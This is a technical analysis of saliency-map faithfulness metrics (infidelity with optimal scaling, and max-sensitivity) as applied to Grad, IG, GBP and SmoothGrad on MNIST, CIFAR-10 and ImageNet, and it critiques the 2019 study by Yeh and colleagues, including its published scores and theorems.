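For a map (p, q), the least-squares conditions for these three changes are 2p + q = 2 and p + 2q = 0, so the best map is (4/3, −2/3). It is off by 1/3 on every change, so its infidelity is 1/9.

More generally, let w be the share of tests that blank both pixels, with the rest split evenly between blanking each pixel alone. The map with the lowest infidelity is then (1 + t, −1 + t), where t = 2w/(1 + 3w). At w = 0 this is Grad's map. As w approaches 1, it approaches (1.5, −0.5), which is IG's map and, in this network, also the Shapley value. Grad's infidelity is w and IG's is (1 − w)/4, so Grad has the lower infidelity when w is below 0.2 and IG does when w is above 0.2, but nothing about the network determines the right value of w.

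Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from other faithfulness metrics. They argue that the choice among such tests is not neutral and that the tester has to justify it by the purpose of the explanation. Their argument also covers the choice of perturbation within infidelity, because the set of comparisons is one of the choices they list. Blanking out squares of an image suits someone who wants to know what happens when an object is partly hidden, but it is a weaker test of whether a map captures the effect of slight changes in brightness.

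### Optimal scaling

Squared errors depend on the size of a map's values as well as their pattern. GBP's values, for instance, may be too large simply because it discards negative signals. To make the comparison fairer, Yeh and colleagues multiply each map by the constant that minimises its infidelity, which they call optimal scaling. They mention this only briefly, in an appendix, but it means the published scores don't penalise a map for the overall size of its values.

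If the constant is β, the infidelity of the scaled map is

E[(βa − b)²] = β²E[a²] − 2βE[ab] + E[b²]

The derivative with respect to β is zero at β = E[ab]/E[a²]. Putting this value back into the formula gives

scaled infidelity = E[b²] − E[ab]²/E[a²]

The term after the minus sign is never negative, so the score cannot exceed E[b²]. An all-zero map, which always predicts no change, has this maximum score.

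When the tester blanks each pixel alone and then both together, GBP predicts losses of 2, 0 and 2, while the actual losses are 1, −1 and 1. This gives E[ab] = 4/3, E[a²] = 8/3 and a best constant of β = 1/2. Scaling changes GBP's map from (2, 0) to (1, 0) and lowers its infidelity from 1 to 1/3, the same as Grad's, whose best constant is 1. Scaled GBP's only error is for blanking pixel 2, while Grad's is for blanking both pixels. IG's best constant is 6/7, which lowers its infidelity from 1/6 to 1/7. Its scaled map no longer adds up to the difference in score between image and baseline, so completeness gives IG no special advantage.

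Scaling has an even larger effect with a noisy baseline. Suppose the noise raises or lowers each pixel of the black image by 0.1, with equal probability. The actual loss is 0.8 if the noise brightens pixel 1 and 1.0 if it darkens that pixel.

| Test at (1, 1) | Grad | IG | GBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time, unscaled | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| One pixel at a time, scaled | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Each pixel and both, unscaled | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1 |
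| Each pixel and both, scaled | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Noisy baseline, unscaled | 0.82 | 0.015 | 1.22 |
| Noisy baseline, scaled | 0.815 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

GBP goes from last place to first. With a black baseline and independent noise of variance σ² at each pixel, M equals xxᵀ plus σ² times the identity matrix. The distance from the best map is then

((Φ − Φ*)·x)² + σ²‖Φ − Φ*‖²

The first term is the squared error in the total predicted loss, and the second is the error in individual pixels. If the noise is small, the first term dominates, and scaling can remove most of it for any map whose total is not close to zero. GBP's map has a total of 2, so roughly halving it brings the total close to the correct value of 1. Grad's values add up to 0, so scaling cannot correct its total.

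GBP's success here is partly justified. The subtracted unit is off near a black image, so pixel 2 hardly affects the score there, and the best map for this test is about (0.95, −0.05). But the test can't show whether a map is right about pixel 2 at the actual image. How much this affects the MNIST scores for raw maps depends on the size of the noise, σ, which is missing from the study's list of experimental settings.

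### Comparing scores across datasets

Dividing a scaled score by its cap gives 1 − c², where

c = E[ab]/√(E[a²]E[b²])

The number c is much like a correlation between predicted and actual losses, so scaling makes infidelity more like Sensitivity-n. But an ordinary correlation subtracts the average from each quantity first, and c does not. If all the squares have the same size, a uniform map, which has the same value at every pixel, predicts the same loss for each square, and its scaled infidelity is the variance of b. A uniform map therefore scores better than the cap, E[b²], whenever the average loss is not zero, even though it contains no information about the image.

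Raw infidelity values are not comparable across datasets because the cap differs from one test to another. Doubling all of a network's class scores leaves every classification the same but quadruples E[b²] and every infidelity score. The 2019 study used different networks and different squares for its datasets. Multiplied Grad maps scored 15.99 on CIFAR-10, where the squares blanked up to 22% of a picture, and 0.25 on ImageNet, where they blanked at most 1.8%. Blanking less of a picture would be expected to change the class score less, so the gap is not evidence that Grad is more faithful on ImageNet.

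The score would be easier to interpret as a fraction of the cap, where 0 means perfect predictions and 1 means useless ones. Readers cannot calculate this fraction because the published tables do not include E[b²]. They can still use the highest scaled score on each dataset as a lower limit for the average cap, since no method's scaled score can exceed it.

### Negative constants and differences between libraries

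The scaling factor β can be negative. If a map's predictions mostly go in the wrong direction, E[ab] is negative and scaling reverses every sign in the map. A map and its exact opposite therefore always get the same scaled score, so a heatmap is not penalized for showing all the evidence for a class as evidence against it. In the example network, the opposite of Grad's map is (−1, 1). Blanking each pixel alone and then both together gives it an unscaled infidelity of 3, nine times Grad's, but scaling reduces this to 1/3, the same as Grad's.

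Yeh and colleagues released their code in the repository chihkuanyeh/saliency_evaluation. The source code of Captum and that of InterpretDL, another open-source library of saliency methods, both give the formula for β above and attribute the normalisation to that repository. Neither library restricts the sign of β, nor does attribench, which uses the same formula. The 2019 scores therefore very probably allow for reversed signs. All three libraries calculate a separate β for each map, so the scaling could reverse a method's map for one image but not for the next. Yeh and colleagues do not report how often β was negative.

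InterpretDL's code also follows the released code in measuring losses in the class score, before the network converts scores into probabilities. Class scores have no fixed limit, so these losses can exceed 1, the maximum for a loss of probability. This is another reason the cap varies between networks.

The libraries also differ in other ways that change the results. Captum lets the user choose the perturbation, draws 10 perturbations by default, and scales only if that option is set. With 10 draws, fitting β lets even a random map score about 10% below the cap on average, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 draws. Quantus also draws 10 by default, blanking 4 × 4 squares, and its documentation lists no option for optimal scaling. One example in the documentation takes the absolute values of the map. In the example network, this would turn Grad's map into (1, 1), which wrongly predicts that blanking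 pixel 2 lowers the score, and would raise its unscaled infidelity from 1/3 to 5/3. InterpretDL uses grey squares 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide, much larger than those used in 2019.

Raw and multiplied maps are also easy to mix up. attribench multiplies the map by the change in brightness, so it needs a raw map, since a multiplied one would count the image twice. InterpretDL adds up the map's values inside the square, so it needs a multiplied map. Captum supports both if the user sets the right option. Someone who passes IG's usual multiplied map and Grad's usual raw map to the same function with the same settings will get a wrong score for one of them.

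### A test with people

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether maps with lower infidelity are more useful to people. Nobody knows which part of a picture an ordinary classifier relies on, so they built two classifiers for which they roughly knew the answer. Each input had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. For the first network, the picture and caption always matched during training. It learned to use the picture, with 90% accuracy from the picture alone and 50%, equal to chance, from the caption alone. For the second network, they replaced the picture 60% of the time with a random one of another class. It learned to use the caption, with 98% accuracy from the caption alone and 50% from the picture alone.

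Sixteen people then saw inputs in which the picture and caption matched, along with the network's prediction and a saliency map, and said which half of the input they thought the network relied on. Each person judged both networks with each of four kinds of map, giving 32 answers per kind. The maps were Grad, Grad-SG (Grad averaged over noisy copies of the image), IG, and the map that minimises infidelity when the perturbation removes either the left or the right half.

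| Method | Infidelity | Share of correct answers | Number correct out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.55 | 0.47 | 15 |
| Grad-SG | 0.38 | 0.50 | 16 |
| IG | 0.35 | 0.53 | 17 |
| Optimal map | 0.00 | 0.88 | 28 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with the human results. The order matches, but each of the first three methods differs from the next by a single answer, and all three are close to the 16 correct answers expected from guessing. With 32 answers, guessing would often give anywhere from 11 to 21 correct. Grad's infidelity is more than 50% higher than IG's, but the study provides no real evidence that people learned more from IG.

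The agreement therefore depends on the optimal map, whose result is very unlikely to be luck, since the chance of getting at least 28 out of 32 by guessing is about 1 in 100,000. But this map had a large advantage. The experimenters constructed it by removing each half of the input and measuring how much the score fell, and they asked participants which half mattered. The map only had to get two totals right, one for each half, which is why its infidelity could be zero. The result is good evidence that a map helps people when its perturbation matches the question they have to answer. It is much weaker evidence that small differences in infidelity between Grad and IG, with noisy baselines or random squares, matter to anyone looking at the maps. The study did not include GBP.

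## The scores on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without smoothing

Yeh and colleagues scored gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on 50 randomly selected images from each dataset. Their discussion of the results covers SmoothGrad and the maps that minimise infidelity, but they never rank the three methods. Any ranking therefore has to come from their published averages, and some details that would help interpret them are missing.

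### The networks and the missing details

Yeh and colleagues trained a convolutional network for MNIST, with a test accuracy above 99%, and used a wide ResNet with 94% accuracy for CIFAR-10. A ResNet is a deep network in which shortcuts carry signals past groups of layers, and a wide one has more units in each layer. They do not say which network produced the ImageNet scores. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 in a separate experiment, a randomisation test, which checks whether a map changes when random numbers replace some of the network's learned weights. A reasonable guess is that the same network also produced the ImageNet scores.

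The other settings, including the all-zero baseline and the number of random samples, were the same for all three datasets, except that the blanked squares were larger for larger images.

Yeh and colleagues define the network's output only as a single real number, which could be the class score or the probability derived from it. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so optimal scaling would keep infidelity at or below 1 if the output were a probability. Grad's infidelity is 2.38 on MNIST and 15.99 on CIFAR-10, so the study cannot have used probabilities for those two datasets. On ImageNet, no method's infidelity exceeds 0.25. Probabilities could produce such values only if blanking less than 2% of a photograph typically shifted the probability by 0.5, which is hard to believe, so the study very likely used class scores throughout.

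A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues asked whether they drew the width of the squares uniformly. The appendix gives only ranges, such as 1 to 15 pixels for CIFAR-10. This matters because infidelity squares the errors, so large squares count for much more than small ones. If all widths are equally likely and the loss of score is proportional to the blanked area, squares 11 to 15 pixels wide would contribute about 86% of the average squared loss on CIFAR-10. Each of these covers 12% to 22% of the image, so the CIFAR-10 scores would mostly reflect how well a map predicts the loss of score when a large part of the image is blanked.

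The paper does not give the range of pixel values either. Pretrained ImageNet networks usually take images with the average colour subtracted, so an all-zero input to them would be mid-grey rather than black. The paper notes that gradient-based maps sometimes miss dark objects. This fits a black baseline better, because multiplying by the image would then give black pixels a score of zero.

### The published scores

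Each cell in the first table gives max-sensitivity and then infidelity. Lower is better for both.

| Multiplied map | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.56 / 2.38 | 1.15 / 15.99 | 1.16 / 0.25 |
| IG | 0.47 / 1.88 | 1.08 / 16.03 | 0.93 / 0.24 |
| GBP | 0.58 / 2.38 | 1.18 / 15.99 | 1.09 / 0.15 |
| SHAP | 0.35 / 1.20 | 0.93 / 5.78 | No score |
| Optimal map for blanked squares | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 2.27 | 1.33 / 0.04 |

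| Raw map, MNIST only | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.86 | 4.12 |
| IG | 0.77 | 2.75 |
| GBP | 0.85 | 4.13 |
| Optimal map for a noisy baseline | 0.35 | 0.51 |

SHAP and the optimal maps are useful reference points. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, has no ImageNet score because it produced only noise there, even after Yeh and colleagues grouped the pixels into 2 × 2 blocks. The optimal maps have the lowest infidelity by construction.

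The raw and multiplied maps were scored with different infidelity tests, so Grad's MNIST scores of 4.12 (raw) and 2.38 (multiplied) are not evidence that its raw map is less faithful.

### IG has the most stable maps

IG has the lowest max-sensitivity of the three methods on every dataset, including for both kinds of map on MNIST. Its lead is largest on ImageNet. For maps of unit length, its score of 0.93 there corresponds to a cosine of about 0.57 between the original map and the most different of the 50 others, compared with about 0.41 for GBP and 0.33 for Grad. On CIFAR-10 all three methods do badly, with cosines of 0.42 for IG, 0.34 for Grad and 0.30 for GBP.

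Yeh and colleagues give no error bars, so the scores alone don't show which of these gaps could be due to chance. With 50 images, the standard error of an average difference is the standard deviation of the per-image differences divided by √50. A gap is therefore larger than two standard errors only if that standard deviation is less than about 3.5 times the gap.

The gap between IG and Grad on ImageNet is 0.23, so the standard deviation would have to be below 0.81. It almost certainly is, because max-sensitivity cannot exceed 2 and rarely goes much above 1.41, the distance between unrelated maps. IG's lead of 0.16 over GBP on ImageNet is nearly as certain. Its leads over Grad on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are 0.09 and 0.07, which require standard deviations below 0.32 and 0.25. That is plausible but not certain. IG's lead over Grad on all three datasets adds some confidence, as does the fact that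 IG averages the slope along a path, and a jump near the image affects only part of that path.

The order of Grad and GBP is much less clear. Their scores differ by 0.01 to 0.03 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is too little to interpret. GBP scores better by 0.07 on ImageNet, but that order could reverse with another 50 photographs.

Multiplying by the image makes MNIST maps considerably more stable, and Grad's sensitivity falls from 0.86 to 0.56. The multiplied maps give most of their weight to the bright strokes of the digit and almost none to the black background. The gradient must therefore be steadier, relative to its size, on the strokes than on the background, because multiplication would make little difference if noise changed every part of the gradient by the same proportion.

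The tests on the three datasets use different networks and different total amounts of noise, so the higher scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't show that saliency maps are inherently less stable for colour photographs. The noise limit of 0.1 applies to each pixel, so the total displacement grows with the number of inputs. The straight-line distance between an original image and a typical noisy copy is about 1.6 on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 22 on ImageNet.

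### The infidelity order changes with the dataset

On MNIST, IG has the lowest infidelity of the three methods, 21% below Grad's for multiplied maps and 33% below it for raw maps.

The study's appendix on adversarial training also gives scores for multiplied maps on an ordinary MNIST network, which provide a rough idea of how reliable such differences are. SHAP and the optimal map have the same scores as in the main results, so the ordinary network is probably the same. The other infidelity scores differ slightly, rising from 2.38 to 2.42 for Grad and GBP and falling from 1.88 to 1.78 for IG. If these are two runs of one experiment, infidelity can shift by 2% to 5% between runs, which is much less than IG's lead on MNIST.

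IG also has the lowest infidelity on the adversarially trained network, at 0.21 against 0.36 for both Grad and GBP. Its max-sensitivity is again the lowest, at 0.16 against 0.21 for the others. All three methods have far lower infidelity than on the ordinary network. This may be because the maps are better, but a network whose class scores vary less would also produce lower infidelity scores.

On CIFAR-10, infidelity doesn't separate the methods. IG scores 16.03, which is 0.25% above the 15.99 of Grad and GBP and well within the shifts on MNIST. This is a little surprising, because the path that could explain IG's lead on MNIST should also give it a lead on CIFAR-10. IG includes slopes on the way to black, and the tests also turn parts of the image black, with squares that cover more of the picture on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

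The reference scores suggest that the three methods tie on CIFAR-10 because all of them do badly. The square root of an infidelity score, which is a typical error in units of class score, is about 4.0 for Grad, IG and GBP, 2.4 for SHAP and 1.5 for the optimal map. One number per pixel can therefore predict the effect of blanking a square far better than these three methods do. When no map predicts much, scaled scores also bunch together near the cap, which is the score of a blank map. On CIFAR-10 the average cap is at least 16.03 and may not be much higher.

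Nobody fitted SHAP to this infidelity test, and it blanks scattered sets of pixels where the test blanks squares. Its infidelity is still about half of Grad's on MNIST and about a third of Grad's on CIFAR-10, and its max-sensitivity is lower than IG's on both datasets. However, SHAP does run the network on partly blanked images, as the test does, while the other three methods rely on gradients. A test that made slight changes in brightness might well have favoured the gradient methods.

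The order changes again on ImageNet, where GBP's infidelity of 0.15 is 40% below Grad's 0.25, although this doesn't settle whether GBP is faithful. Grad and IG, at 0.24, are effectively tied, because their unrounded scores could be almost equal. GBP's lead is too large to come from rounding, but it is less secure than IG's lead in stability. Infidelity has no upper limit, so a few images can dominate the average. An average gap of 0.10 over 50 images is a total of 5, so a single photograph on which Grad's infidelity was 5 points higher than GBP's would be enough to produce it. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but ruling it out would require the scores for individual images.

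On ImageNet, GBP's score is nearly halfway from Grad's score to the optimal map's, and IG's is about 5% of the way. On MNIST, IG's score is about a quarter of the way for multiplied maps and 38% of the way for raw ones.

The optimal score for MNIST is probably a little too good as a target. Blanking a black pixel changes nothing, so the perturbations cannot determine its raw attribution. Yeh and colleagues avoided this problem by solving directly for the multiplied map, replacing the change in brightness with a list of ones and zeros that marks which pixels the square covers. They describe this as equivalent to the original problem, but it lets the optimal map assign nonzero values to black pixels, where the multiplied maps of Grad, IG and GBP are always zero. Most of an MNIST image is black, so some of the optimal map's advantage may come from those pixels.

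### An optimal map that is very unstable

On ImageNet, the optimal map has by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but also the worst max-sensitivity, 1.33. That sensitivity corresponds to a cosine of only 0.12, so a little noise in the photograph can produce an almost unrelated map. Yeh and colleagues do not discuss the sensitivity score.

The size of the squares may explain much of this result. Every square on ImageNet is at least 10 pixels wide, and a fine checkerboard of positive and negative values adds up to roughly zero inside any square that large. Adding such a pattern to a map hardly changes the map's predictions, so infidelity depends very little on fine detail, while max-sensitivity is affected by every change in that detail. The result is therefore compatible with the study's proof that unstable predictions can force high infidelity, because a map's predictions can be stable even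 when its individual pixel values are not.

The sample was also small for a 224 × 224 crop. Yeh and colleagues estimated the optimal map from 20,000 random squares, and the crop has 12,544 blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, so there were about 1.6 squares per block. If they drew new squares for every noisy copy of the photograph, the maps would differ even without the noise. The same number of squares gives about 26 per pixel on MNIST, where the optimal map is the most stable of all. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 had about 20 squares per pixel and its optimal map still scored 0.99.

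### Grad and GBP score almost alike on the small datasets

Grad and GBP score almost the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On both datasets, their infidelity is the same to two decimal places for the multiplied maps and differs by 0.01 for the raw maps. In the main results, their max-sensitivity differs by at most 0.03. They also tie on the adversarially trained network, and after smoothing, their infidelity scores in the main results still differ by at most 0.01.

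It is odd that GBP and Grad get the same scores on all these tests, because GBP discards every negative signal that reaches a ReLU, and a trained network normally has many of them. Suppose that the negative signals at a single layer account for half of the squared length of Grad's map and are unrelated to the rest. Removing them would leave a map with a cosine of about 0.71 to the original, and GBP repeats the removal at every layer. Two maps that different could get the same score on one test by chance, but probably not on all of them.

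On CIFAR-10, the two infidelity scores could be close even if the maps are different. If neither map predicts the effect of blanking squares, optimal scaling gives both the score of a blank map. This is only a partial explanation, because smoothing lowers both scores by about 2 points, which would be a strange coincidence if the maps were unrelated. Their max-sensitivity scores are also close, and those don't depend on how well a map predicts anything.

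A simpler possibility is that the guided rule never took effect on these networks. *Saliency Image*, a documentation page for the Python library DNNBrain, says that plain and guided maps differ only in how the ReLU is treated. If a program doesn't apply the guided rule at any ReLU, it will therefore return the Grad map labelled as GBP, and the user may not notice.

Such failures can depend on how the network is coded. According to *Saliency Methods*, a code repository for the neural network software PyTorch, GBP does not work properly on the Inception and GoogLeNet networks unless the user modifies them so that every ReLU is a module (a named component of the network) rather than a function call. PyTorch programs commonly implement GBP by attaching the guided rule to each ReLU module. They cannot attach it to a function call, so the ordinary backward rule applies there.

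This would also explain the different result on ImageNet, where GBP's infidelity is well below Grad's, so the guided rule must have had some effect. Apart from those two networks, the repository's methods are supposed to work unmodified on the models in torchvision, PyTorch's standard collection, which includes ResNet-50. If Yeh and colleagues took their ImageNet network from torchvision, and their two smaller networks called ReLU as a function, we would expect scores much like the ones they reported.

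That is still a conjecture. Yeh and colleagues released their code, but the paper does not describe how they implemented GBP, and none of the three NeurIPS reviewers commented on the matching scores. Settling the question would require checking how the code applies the guided rule and how the two smaller networks call their ReLUs. A rule that took effect at only a few ReLUs might also fit the scores. Until somebody explains the likeness, it would be unwise to use the MNIST and CIFAR-10 scores as evidence for or against GBP. Only the ImageNet scores clearly come from a version of GBP that differs from Grad, and the paper does not identify the network used to produce them.

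## What smoothing does to the scores

Yeh and colleagues also scored each of the three methods combined with SmoothGrad, which averages a method's maps over many noisy copies of the image. Smoothing can change a score more than switching to a different method. On MNIST, for instance, smoothing lowers the max-sensitivity of multiplied Grad from 0.56 to 0.28, while replacing Grad with IG lowers it only to 0.47.

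### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from the observation that gradients fluctuate. They moved a photograph slightly towards a noisy copy that looked identical to it, and tracked the derivatives of the class score with respect to a single pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives changed sharply. They argued that a local average would mean more than the gradient at any one point, and proposed

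Φ_SG(x) = (1/n) × [Φ(x + ε₁) + Φ(x + ε₂) + … + Φ(x + εₙ)]

where Φ is any saliency method, n is the number of copies and each ε is a fresh sample of random noise.

Smilkov and colleagues used Gaussian noise and chose the settings by eye. A standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range looked best, though the ideal level depended on the image, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. In 200 photographs, the smoothed gradient highlighted objects more coherently than Grad or IG did. GBP could give even sharper maps, but it tended to fail on uniform backgrounds. Smoothing also made the IG and GBP maps look more coherent. They acknowledged that they could not tell in advance whether the speckle in a gradient map is an artefact or reflects how the network works. If it reflects how the network works, removing it makes the map less faithful.

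Yeh and colleagues averaged over 200 noisy copies of each image, drawing the noise uniformly from -0.2 to 0.2 at each pixel. Its standard deviation is about 0.115, which is near the low end of the 2017 range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) recommends similar settings, with noise of 5% to 20% and about 50 copies. With 200 copies and 50 IG steps, IG-SG needs 10,000 backward passes per map.

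The example network, 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows how averaging helps. At (0.55, 0.55), the subtracted unit is on in 72% of the noisy copies, which gives a Grad map of (1, −1), and off in the other 28%, which gives (2, 0). The average is (1.28, −0.72). At (0.45, 0.45), the shares are reversed, so the average is (1.72, −0.28). Grad's map jumps between these two images, but the smoothed map changes gradually. With a radius of 0.1 per pixel, smoothing cuts the max-sensitivity at (0.55, 0.55) from 0.77 to 0.35.

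### The smoothed scores

The first table gives max-sensitivity and then infidelity for each smoothed method, and the second gives the change from the unsmoothed score. Lower scores are better.

| Method | MNIST, raw | MNIST, multiplied | CIFAR-10, multiplied | ImageNet, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-SG | 0.23 / 1.84 | 0.28 / 1.89 | 1.15 / 13.94 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| IG-SG | 0.22 / 1.52 | 0.26 / 1.72 | 0.90 / 15.90 | 0.48 / 0.23 |
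| GBP-SG | 0.23 / 1.84 | 0.29 / 1.88 | 1.15 / 13.93 | 0.41 / 0.15 |

| Change | MNIST, raw | MNIST, multiplied | CIFAR-10, multiplied | ImageNet, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | −73% / −55% | −50% / −21% | 0% / −13% | −49% / −4% |
| IG | −71% / −45% | −45% / −9% | −17% / −1% | −48% / −4% |
| GBP | −73% / −55% | −50% / −21% | −3% / −13% | −62% / 0% |

SmoothGrad improves the score in 22 of 24 comparisons, at two decimal places, and worsens none. The two unchanged scores are Grad's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10, at 1.15, and GBP's infidelity on ImageNet, at 0.15. Yeh and colleagues report that SmoothGrad improves both measures for all methods on all datasets, which is slightly too strong. Their introduction says "in most cases", which is more accurate.

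Some of the 22 improvements are too small to be meaningful. On ImageNet, the infidelity of Grad and IG falls by 0.01, which could be almost entirely due to rounding. On CIFAR-10, IG's infidelity falls by less than 1%, which is well within the apparent variation between runs on MNIST. Smoothing clearly makes maps much more stable on MNIST and ImageNet. It also clearly lowers infidelity on MNIST and, for Grad and GBP, on CIFAR-10.

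For multiplied maps, smoothing closes about 26% of the gap between Grad's infidelity and the optimal map's on MNIST, 15% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNet. For raw maps on MNIST it closes 63% of the gap, but the noisy-baseline test favours smoothing. If the noise is small, a scaled map does well on that test when its total over the digit is large compared with its overall length. Averaging cancels erratic values, which shortens the map but can leave the total much the same. A smoothed map can therefore score well without being more accurate about individual pixels.

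### Where the order of the methods changes

On MNIST, IG still has the lowest scores on both measures after smoothing, but its lead is smaller. Its infidelity was 21% below Grad's for multiplied maps before smoothing and is 9% below after. Grad-SG has almost the same infidelity as plain IG (1.89 against 1.88) and a much lower max-sensitivity.

On CIFAR-10, all three methods had nearly the same infidelity before smoothing. After smoothing, IG-SG scored 15.90 while Grad-SG and GBP-SG scored about 13.9, so IG became the least faithful by this test, though it remained the most stable. This may be partly because the same noise smooths IG less. IG follows a path from a black image to each noisy copy, and the noise grows steadily from zero to full size along the path, so on average it is half as large as it is for Grad.

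Without smoothing, IG is the most stable method on ImageNet, with a max-sensitivity of 0.93 against 1.09 for GBP. With smoothing, GBP-SG is more stable than IG-SG, at 0.41 against 0.48, though a gap this small could be due to chance. GBP-SG also ties with plain GBP for the lowest infidelity of the six methods, so smoothing removes the apparent trade-off between robustness and faithfulness in the unsmoothed ImageNet scores.

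*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) reports that the smoothed gradient is more robust than Grad and IG, in theory and in experiments. The 2019 scores are consistent with this on MNIST and ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, where Grad-SG scores 1.15 and plain IG scores 1.08.

It is strange that 200 copies do nothing for Grad's stability on CIFAR-10. One possible contributor is random error in the average itself. If the program draws new noise for every map, two smoothed maps of the very same image will differ. Suppose that the maps of two noisy copies have a cosine of ρ on average. Two independent averages of n copies then have a cosine of roughly

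ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For ρ = 0.05 and n = 200 this is 0.91, so the scaled maps would be about 0.42 apart even if the image did not change. Random error alone would produce a score of 1.15 only if ρ were about 0.003, meaning that the copies' maps had almost nothing in common. That is unlikely, but random error could account for a good part of the smaller smoothed scores on the other datasets. The study does not report whether it reused the noise.

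The paper's appendix contains another set of smoothed scores for multiplied maps on MNIST. On the ordinary network, smoothing lowers Grad's infidelity from 2.42 to 1.88 and GBP's from 2.42 to 1.82, much as in the main results. But IG's infidelity only falls from 1.78 to 1.77, so its 9% improvement in the main results may be largely chance. Max-sensitivity falls by about a fifth for each method, to 1.82 for Grad, 1.69 for IG and 1.83 for GBP. These max-sensitivity scores are on a different scale from those in the main results.

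On a network trained to resist adversarial images, smoothing lowers max-sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.13 for Grad and GBP and from 0.16 to 0.11 for IG. Infidelity falls by only 0.01 for all three, to 0.35 for Grad and GBP and 0.20 for IG. This makes sense if such training has already removed most of the fluctuations.

In the May 2019 draft, Yeh and colleagues reported sensitivities of 0.37 for Grad-SG, 0.34 for IG-SG and 0.37 for GBP-SG. In the final paper they reported 0.23, 0.22 and 0.23, with the same infidelity scores, and did not explain the change. It affects the comparison with the map that minimises infidelity, which has a sensitivity of 0.35. That map was about as stable as the smoothed maps in the draft but is clearly less stable than they are in the final version.

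### The bound on max-sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues support these results with two theorems. Write Φₖ for the smoothed map and k(x, z) for the weight that smoothing gives to the map of a nearby image z when it explains x. The first theorem states that

max-sensitivity(Φₖ, x) ≤ ∫ max-sensitivity(Φ, z) k(x, z) dz

The smoothed map is at most as sensitive as the noisy copies' original maps are on average. This is because shifting the image shifts every copy by the same amount, so the change in the smoothed map is the average of the changes in the copies' maps. The average of several changes can't be longer than their average length.

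The right-hand side is an average over the neighbourhood, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement at the image itself. In the example network, a change of 0.1 per pixel from (0.65, 0.65) does not reach the line where Grad's map jumps, so Grad's max-sensitivity there is 0. The smoothing noise does reach the line, which raises the score to 0.24. Smoothing spreads a jump over a wider area, which lowers max-sensitivity for images close to the jump and raises it for those a little further away.

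The theorem also concerns maps at their original size, whereas the study scaled each map to unit length before measuring sensitivity, and the bound can fail for scaled maps. For example, with a single pixel x and the score −|x − 0.5|, the slope is 1 below mid-grey and −1 above it. At x = 0.55, the theorem's limit, the average on the right-hand side, is 1. Smoothing with a radius of 0.2 gives −0.25 at 0.55 and 0.25 at 0.45, and the smoothed map changes by at most 0.5 within the test radius, which is within the limit. But scaling turns −0.25 and 0.25 into −1 and 1, so the measured sensitivity is 2, twice the limit. Where averaging cancels most of a map, scaling magnifies what is left. The theorem is therefore compatible with Grad's unchanged score on CIFAR-10.

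### The bound on infidelity

The second theorem is more surprising, because one might expect smoothing to blur away real information. It states that

infidelity(Φₖ, x) ≤ [C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)] × ∫ infidelity(Φ, z) k(x, z) dz

Both constants are ratios of mean squared quantities, taken at the worst image. To define them, we use each noisy copy's map to predict how much the original image's score will fall when the tester perturbs that image, and we call the error in each prediction a miss.

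- C₁ compares the network with the map. Its numerator is how much the actual loss of score differs between the copies and the original, and its denominator is the average squared miss. It is small when the network behaves steadily but the map does not.
- C₂ is the square of the average miss divided by the average squared miss. If half the copies predict a loss that is too high by 1 and half predict one that is too low by 1, the misses cancel and C₂ is 0. If all the copies miss by the same amount, C₂ is 1 and averaging achieves nothing.

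The theorem requires C₁ to be at most 1/√2, or about 0.71, but this condition is wrong. At C₁ = 0.71 the factor 1 − 2√C₁ is about −0.68, so the bound would be negative or zero, and a mean squared error can't be negative. The bound only makes sense for C₁ below 1/4. Even then, it guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood average only if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁, which is 0.6 when C₁ = 0.04.

The error is easy to repair. The proof drops a helpful term, and applying the triangle inequality to the root-mean-square errors instead gives the factor C₂ / (1 − √C₁)², which is valid for any C₁ below 1, so the idea behind the theorem still holds. But Yeh and colleagues do not report C₁ or C₂ for any of their networks, so it is unclear whether the theorem explains their scores. The theorem also describes infidelity without optimal scaling.

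They illustrate the idea with a function of two inputs whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At the point (20, 11.9), the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the second input is irrelevant. But raising that input by 4 raises the output from 16 to 18. Smoothing over a very large area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the increase of 2. For a change of 0.05, however, the plain gradient gives exactly the right prediction and the smoothed one does not.

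Whether smoothing lowers infidelity depends on the size of the changes the tester makes. Grad is by definition the best map for tiny changes, so smoothing can only make it worse for those. Both of the 2019 tests use large changes. If the tester blanks each pixel alone and then both together in the example network at (0.55, 0.55), smoothing lowers Grad's infidelity from 0.47 to 0.22, or to 0.18 with optimal scaling. IG's infidelity is below 0.01 without smoothing.

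### How much noise, and how many copies

Yeh and colleagues varied the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 for raw Grad maps on MNIST. As the radius grew, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. This is the paper's best evidence about smoothing, because it shows that a moderate amount can improve both scores, but that further gains in stability eventually make the maps less faithful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise at a radius of 2.0 is larger than the whole range from black to white, so the noisy copies of the image are mostly static and the averaged map reflects little of the particular digit.

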